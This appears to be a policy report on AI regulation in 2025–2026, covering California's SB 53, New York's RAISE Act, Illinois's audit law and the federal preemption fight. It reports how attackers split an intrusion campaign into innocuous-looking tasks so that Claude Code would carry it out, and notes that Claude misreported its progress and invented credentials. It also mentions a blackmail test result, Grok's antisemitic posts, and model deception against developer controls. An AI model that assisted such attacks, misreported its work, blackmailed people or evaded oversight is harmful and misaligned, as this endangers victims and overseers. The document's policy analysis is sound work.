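On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, using Claude to break into computer systems. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) summarised the report in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The group had tried to enter about 30 targets, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in several cases. Because the campaign had real victims, it came closer than any safety test to what Birkland calls a focusing event.

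The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and split the operation into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Claude scanned networks, tested weaknesses, collected login details, moved between machines and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions, such as when to exploit a weakness and which data to take. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September, then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts, notifying victims and working with the authorities.

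Anthropic's estimate of how much of the attack Claude carried out is open to doubt. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes exaggerated its progress or invented login details and findings, so doing a large share of the work doesn't mean it accounted for a large share of the success. The percentage also depends on what counts as a unit of work, and Anthropic had the records needed to calculate it. Security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical traces others would need to verify the attack or look for it in their own systems. These objections cast more doubt on how autonomous and novel the attack was than on whether hackers had misused Claude.

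Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for AI regulation to become a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking to capture regulation were scaring the public with dubious studies. Less than two weeks after the report, the House committee asked Amodei to testify at a hearing on 17 December. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) noted that this would be the first time an Anthropic executive appeared before Congress about the campaign.

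The committee's letter was mainly about China and national defence. The committee praised Anthropic's "central role" in detecting the operation, and noted that the attackers had succeeded even though the provider had strong safeguards and responded quickly. That could be an argument for stricter safeguards, but the committee also stressed that the same AI capabilities could strengthen cyber defence. The planned hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services. Legislators had less reason to look for fault in the developer because they could blame a foreign government.

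### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and blamed a faulty update to the chatbot's instructions. This was the year's plainest public AI failure because it was sudden, anyone on X could see it, and the company responsible was obvious. Officials and the public learned of it at the same time, which was not true of the espionage campaign.

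Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk about Grok's posts. But within a week, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Grok's output when she questioned the xAI contract.

No proposal fitted the episode. The version of SB 53 before the California Assembly that month defined catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The offensive posts fell far below that threshold, so a law against catastrophic risk would not have forbidden them, though they could support a general argument that xAI had weak controls. Reports about chatbots and the deaths of young users could affect politics more directly, because families could sue and legislators could propose protections for children.

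### Warnings about jobs and superintelligence

Organised warnings do not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, since the people who issue them choose the date and the message. They can still introduce a number or a slogan into public debate. On 28 May, less than a week after Opus 4 was released, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

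Politicians found the forecast easy to use because it concerned voters' jobs. In November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make employers report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley cited expert projections of 10 to 20% unemployment, the same range Amodei had given. The reports would have provided evidence on whether such forecasts were coming true, but the bill would not have made models safer.

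On 22 October, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The statement called for a prohibition on developing such AI until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

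This breadth suggested that concern about the issue was not confined to one party, but the statement did not mention a bill, an agency or a way to verify a ban. It also came after California had enacted SB 53, the year's main American law on catastrophic risk, so it cannot have helped to pass that law. Its influence on legislation in 2025 is hard to detect. It may have mattered later, since Birkland looks for an event's effects over the following two years.

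### The cost of candour

Because so much of the evidence came from developers, they could influence how much attention they attracted. A developer that publishes an alarming test result will face questions about it. Withholding the result harms the developer only if the result leaks or something goes wrong. That may be unlikely when no law requires publication and outsiders cannot repeat the tests before release. A developer can make it even less likely by not running the test.

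After the blackmail episode, Anthropic tested 16 models and reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that the problem was not unique to its own, according to the software developer Willison. By then, the public story was already about Claude. Developers that had not run or published a similar test had avoided the first round of headlines, regardless of how their models would have behaved.

Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic's full report on Opus 4 with recent model cards from Google and OpenAI that had been late or missing, and noted that both companies had faced criticism for this. But such criticism is a much smaller story than a chatbot blackmailing an engineer.

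Defenders of disclosure reply that it earns officials' trust and gives developers a say in the rules. Clark used Anthropic's record of publishing to reassure Congress, and the Homeland Security committee treated the company as a source of expertise on the espionage campaign. In California, the companies' reports became evidence for a disclosure law that would require less new work from developers that already published their tests. If LeCun is right that alarming reports help a company obtain rules that suit it, publishing them may be good business rather than a sacrifice.

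The bill also addressed part of the candour problem. The July version of SB 53 treated a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls as a reportable safety incident, unless the deception occurred during a test designed to provoke it. A company could therefore test for such behaviour without having to report every instance it found. The bill would also have required developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, which would make withholding them riskier if the state could detect it. ARI objected that SB 53 gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

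The 2025 cases support the reply better than the fear. Anthropic received uncomfortable questions and a request to testify, but neither the blackmail test nor the espionage report brought it a penalty in these episodes, and officials used its findings to argue for the kind of rules it could accept. This evidence comes mostly from one company, which told Congress that it wanted a federal framework. A developer that opposed regulation might have seen less benefit in publishing the same results. Officials' goodwill also had limits. In 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar called for hearings and an investigation into the company's culpability.

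## Bills, laws and the fight over who may regulate

American states introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 150. Most of these laws do not single out frontier developers, but two set safety duties for them. That year the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the European Commission proposed to delay part of the EU's AI law.

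### From attention to binding law

By one measure, Congress paid more attention to AI in 2023 than in 2025. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37% of the witnesses in the Congress that began in 2025, up from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18.

Stanford HAI also counts 58 federal AI regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016, but the count includes executive orders that loosen rules, such as Trump's January order telling agencies to drop measures taken under Biden's AI order. The Executive Office of the President alone issued 28 regulatory actions on AI that year. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes, but sets no rules on catastrophic risk.

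The states did most of the legislating, but counts of how much differ. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from the tracking service MultiState.ai, gives one set of totals. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives another, from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, in *The State of State AI*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a fourth count, by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

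| Who counted | Bills in 2025 | Laws in 2025 | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState.ai | 1,208 | 144 | AI-related state bills |
| CCIA | 1,134 | 131 | State AI bills |
| New York University | – | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data-centre laws counted separately |
| Stanford HAI | – | 150 | Laws whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence" |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | About 9% of the bills | Bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI |

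The totals differ mainly because each organization defines AI legislation differently. Stanford HAI's count includes a law on another subject that mentions artificial intelligence once, but omits a law that refers only to "synthetic media". The Future of Privacy Forum left out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education, because these seldom create duties for AI companies. Its count therefore excludes many laws on deepfakes, which made up 67 of the 144 laws counted by MultiState.ai. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tracks only bills that apply across many sectors, so it follows dozens rather than hundreds.

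MultiState.ai's figures also show attention growing faster than lawmaking. The number of bills rose from 634 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025 (91%), while the number of laws rose from 99 to 144 (45%), so the number of laws per 100 bills fell from about 16 to 12. The number of laws rose partly because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Stanford HAI counted 12 AI laws enacted in Texas alone in 2025.

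Only 28 of the 144 laws placed requirements on private companies, and most of those covered one industry or use. Two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, required frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That is about one law for every 600 bills. Neither took effect in 2025, but the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

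Frontier developers must also obey some broader laws. For example, a company that offers a companion chatbot in California must follow the state's rules on suicidal content, no matter how much computing power it used to train the model.

Broad AI laws did badly in 2025. Supporters had hoped other states would copy Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and housing. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Connecticut's failed, and Colorado postponed its law to mid-2026. Texas passed a general AI law only after removing most of the duties it would have placed on companies. Gluck and colleagues describe a shift from sweeping frameworks to narrower laws based on disclosure. SB 53 fits that pattern, which suggests that it passed partly because it required less than SB 1047 would have.

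### The moratorium

The federal government had begun moving in the other direction in January. Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed another that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and called for an action plan within 180 days. On 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. The January order is the better evidence of a turn away from safety, because it targeted existing safety measures. The refusal to sign is only weak evidence, because the declaration was not mainly about catastrophic risk.

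In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI rules to the budget bill that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill". It would have barred states from enforcing laws aimed at AI, including any like SB 53, for ten years. This was an extreme form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, because Congress would have suspended the states' rules without replacing them with its own.

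Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the moratorium in the Senate. His committee's version, published on 5 June, linked it to $500 million of new federal money for broadband, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The procedure that let Republicans pass the budget with a simple majority is meant for measures that affect federal spending or revenue, which helps explain the link.

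Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the final voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had argued that even the compromise gave technology companies new protection from lawsuits and regulation. Blackburn then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

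The coalition against the moratorium included people who agreed on little else about AI:

- Republican state legislators, attorneys general and governors, who had their own laws to defend
- Democratic officials, including Governor Newsom of California
- consumer groups, whose members telephoned senators
- advocates for children's safety, with whom Blackburn had worked on earlier bills

Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups for the defeat. He did not mention the many Republican state officials who had opposed him, as Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) called the proposal a gift to the technology industry.

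These opponents mostly wanted to protect consumers, children and the powers of the states. In a statement after the vote, Cantwell gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples of what states could regulate, but did not include catastrophic risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A coalition concerned largely with other harms thus removed an obstacle to SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

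The vote shows that this moratorium had lost its backing, but not that all 99 senators who voted to remove it opposed every kind of preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the compromise had failed, and Thom Tillis, the one senator who voted to keep it, opposed the wider budget bill. By November, Republicans were again seeking support for preemption, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

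### The Action Plan, the EU delay and the December order

On 23 July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which set out policies on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. It issued executive orders on data centres, AI exports and government purchasing alongside the plan. The government was now mainly trying to help companies build and sell AI faster, and it treated state regulation as an obstacle.

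The European Union also became more concerned about the burden of its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This postponement became law in July 2026. The delay did little for frontier developers' main business, because the separate duties for general-purpose models were already in force, but it suggested to companies that the EU might give way on other deadlines.

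With no moratorium from Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Secretary of Commerce to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and withhold their federal broadband funding for purposes other than building networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented these steps as protecting innovators from inconsistent and costly state rules.

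The order called for a single federal standard that would still leave some subjects to the states. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists these subjects as child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, states' own use and purchase of AI, and other topics to be decided later. Catastrophic risk is not on the list, so the order left SB 53 open to federal challenge while sparing many of the laws that had united the moratorium's opponents.

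Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state regulation. He is right that the order alone does neither. To overturn a state law, the government has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law, and Congress had passed no general AI law. The order could still influence a state that feared a long court case or the loss of its grant.

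### The argument from a patchwork of state laws

Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of AI rules. The argument has four premises:

1. States are passing many AI laws that differ from one another.
2. A company that operates nationwide has to comply with all of them, and some may conflict.
3. The cost falls hardest on small companies and slows innovation.
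4. Federal preemption would remove that cost without sacrificing needed protection.

The administration supported the claim about numbers by citing more than 1,000 state bills with differing requirements, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. But companies do not have to comply with a bill unless it becomes law, and few of the laws that states enacted in 2025 placed duties on private companies. States also copy one another, and most of the companion-chatbot laws passed in 2026 build on those of California and New York. Supporters of the claim can fairly answer that the number of laws keeps growing and that states change what they copy. For example, Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill in 2026 that added yearly outside audits to the duties in the California and New York laws.

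A developer can comply with two different state laws if one requires a safety report and the other requires the same report plus an audit. Compliance is harder when obeying one law means breaking another. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. That problem is real, but it does not come from frontier safety law. Butler replied that courts can already resolve direct conflicts between state and federal requirements under ordinary preemption law. That doctrine would not settle a conflict between two states, and the strictest large state would still set policy for people who cannot vote there.

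Schruers argued that the cost of inconsistent rules falls most heavily on smaller businesses, some of which might withdraw from certain states. This argument is plausible for laws that cover any company using AI, but much weaker against frontier laws, which usually exempt small companies. For example, a 2026 Utah bill applied only to developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and imposed its strictest requirements only on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

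CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it uses CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

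Whether preemption would preserve needed protection depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The 2025 moratorium included no replacement, so the case for a uniform standard did not support it. Schruers himself said that preemption was not an end in itself and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposed even a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He called the states laboratories of democracy whose experiments could guide Congress.

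Fiefia nevertheless thought that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states dealt with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The National Governors Association took a similar view in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The case for a national rule is therefore strongest in frontier safety, because a failure in one state could harm people everywhere and the few companies concerned sell the same models nationwide. This supports passing a federal law before removing the state laws, since removing them first would leave the United States without any statutory safety duties specific to frontier developers.

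### Where preemption stands

By the start of December 2026, Congress had still not preempted state AI laws, and the administration's legal campaign had produced little. The Justice Department announced its AI task force in January 2026, then said in November that a new Super Intelligence Task Force would absorb the earlier group's work (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). The new body coordinates prosecutions of AI misuse as well as civil cases.

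Colorado was the first major target. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its law, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies on notices to consumers and, according to EPIC, drops important testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had by then repealed the law. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law.

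xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people, arguing that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department filed in its support. On 4 September the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. The ruling offers little guidance on preemption because xAI's claim rested on the First Amendment.

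Political pressure may have achieved more than litigation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Republican-controlled Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Republican voters evidently did not reject him for supporting AI regulation, though the result does not show why they chose him.

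The effect of federal pressure on states as a whole is harder to judge. In 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 39 states and 121 laws by the same date in 2025. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws and moved legislators towards permitted subjects such as child safety and data centres. But both subjects were popular anyway, and part of the drop could be because four state legislatures hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

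Broadband funding figures are weak evidence that the threat to that money deterred states from passing AI laws. States that had passed AI laws by July had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for states that had not. But the order reverses if California, which Brennen expected to legislate later in the year, is counted among the states with laws.

In Congress, proposals to preempt state AI laws have become narrower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers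 only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state frontier laws.

A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September for federal safety standards that would leave state law intact, as Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote.

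On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act based on "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, displacing weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in force. The bill would then guarantee basic rules everywhere instead of limiting what states may require. Companies would still face much of the variation between state laws that they complain about, and someone would have to decide which of two different laws is "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists that question among those still open.

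Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan had not released the full text. The new Democratic majorities, about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. A federal law will therefore need some Republican support and, in practice, Trump's. Without a federal law, the state laws on frontier AI remain enforceable unless a court blocks them.

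## Legal duties to disclose how catastrophic risk is managed

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but let them choose the method. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan that states which dangers they test for, which test results would call for action and what they would then do. No official has to approve the plan. In 2026 Illinois adopted the same approach and added outside audits. The EU's rules require more of developers, but less of the information is made public.

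### Whom SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can qualify.

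California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about its new models and report serious incidents, and it bars them from retaliating against certain whistleblowers. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, so it may apply to companies elsewhere.

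### The risks and incidents it defines

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve the model doing one of these things:

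- providing "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, falls in share prices, and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

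The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps a person build a weapon, but not one that helps a person attack a power grid if that person meaningfully supervises the attack. People made the main decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, so a similar campaign might fall outside the law even if it did billions of dollars of damage.

Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

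- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

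Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone is harmed, and the developer makes the initial judgement about whether the deception shows a materially higher risk. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to tell the state, even though the thieves could then run the model without its safeguards.

### What developers must publish

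A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Several concern the if-then structure already found in voluntary frameworks: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards tied to them, and the review of both before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself. Others concern the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the danger that a model will get around oversight inside the company.

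SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. According to the California Legislature's (2025) Assembly floor analysis, developers must say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them.

SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, so ignoring the framework breaks the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked only embarrassment. For example, if a framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, releasing a model without that test is a violation.

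A developer can still lawfully weaken its framework, as long as it does so openly. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The state has no power to reject the justification.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement.

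SB 53 lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

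### What only the state sees

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

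These documents are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines details of the incidents it has reviewed, so the public may learn that an incident happened without learning whose model was involved.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors each quarter.

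If a covered employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong but applies to a small group, since covered employees are only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

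Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers that do the same things face no civil penalty under the law.

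Trade groups complained that the bill would impose a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days for companies to correct mistakes. But $1 million is the maximum, and a court that had to consider severity would have little reason to impose it for a clerical error. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than four and a half hours. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation started at $10 million.

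### From "trust but verify" to SB 53

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". The sponsors of SB 53 traced four parts of the bill to that report in a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The report called for openness about risks and the measures against them, which became the bill's requirement to publish a framework. It described tests before release as vital early indicators, and SB 53 requires a summary of their results. It favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and California now accepts both. It also suggested protecting employees who report dangers that break no existing law.

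Most of this belongs to the "trust" half. The report also valued independent assessment and legal protection for researchers who test models without a developer's permission. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require independent testing or protect those researchers.

The law also departs from the report on which developers to cover. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The trade groups quoted this passage to argue against the bill's revenue threshold. Their objection is sound on safety grounds, since a pathogen made with help from a small company's model is just as dangerous. The threshold makes more sense as a way to spare small companies the cost of writing frameworks. SB 53 keeps some duties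 for any developer above 10^26 operations, but it doesn't cover a capable model that took less computing power.

The legislature made further cuts late in the process. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists thirteen recent amendments, and these did the most to weaken the bill:

- They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
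- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. A state department will instead recommend changes to the legislature each year.
- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They made assessments of internal use confidential and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

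One change went the other way. The final law lowered the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to 50. This brings more risks within the definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not help anyone check what companies say about those risks.

Removing the audits removed most of the "verify" half, a gap that ARI later criticised. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, a week after the last amendments. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

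### New York moved towards California

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. As passed, it would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, according to MultiState. *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill's safety incidents included unauthorised access to a model's weights, the escape of those weights, and the failure of critical controls. Such an incident would have counted if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if it had hurt nobody.

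Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this practice, known as chapter amendment, as an alternative to a veto. The agreed amendments replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

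The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, its thresholds, and the ten subjects of the framework match California's. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The Act does not forbid dangerous releases, has no whistleblower section, and requires no audit.

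New York is still stricter than California in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it happened. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only their approach. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their main owners and contacts, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. They must also pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law.

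The office can also write regulations, and may consider requiring further reports or publications. This power could be the most important difference between the two states' laws, because California's legislature has to pass a new law to require more information from developers, whereas New York's office may be able to do so by regulation.

### Illinois added audits

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

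The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's text but uses New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. It also includes the whistleblower protections that New York left out. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. The duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer has published and any other material the audit reasonably requires, though the developer may insist that auditors read it on site and take no notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and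 assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which the state also receives.

An audit of this kind can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the auditor cannot fail a company for promising too little, because the audit checks compliance with a law that lets the company set its own standard. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. Rules on financial interests reduce this conflict of interest but cannot remove it.

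Law firms disagree about whether three such statutes amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say that Illinois's law adds to a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model. The statutes use almost identical wording on the important questions of who is covered and what a framework contains, which supports the second view, but they differ on filings, deadlines and audits.

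### The European duties

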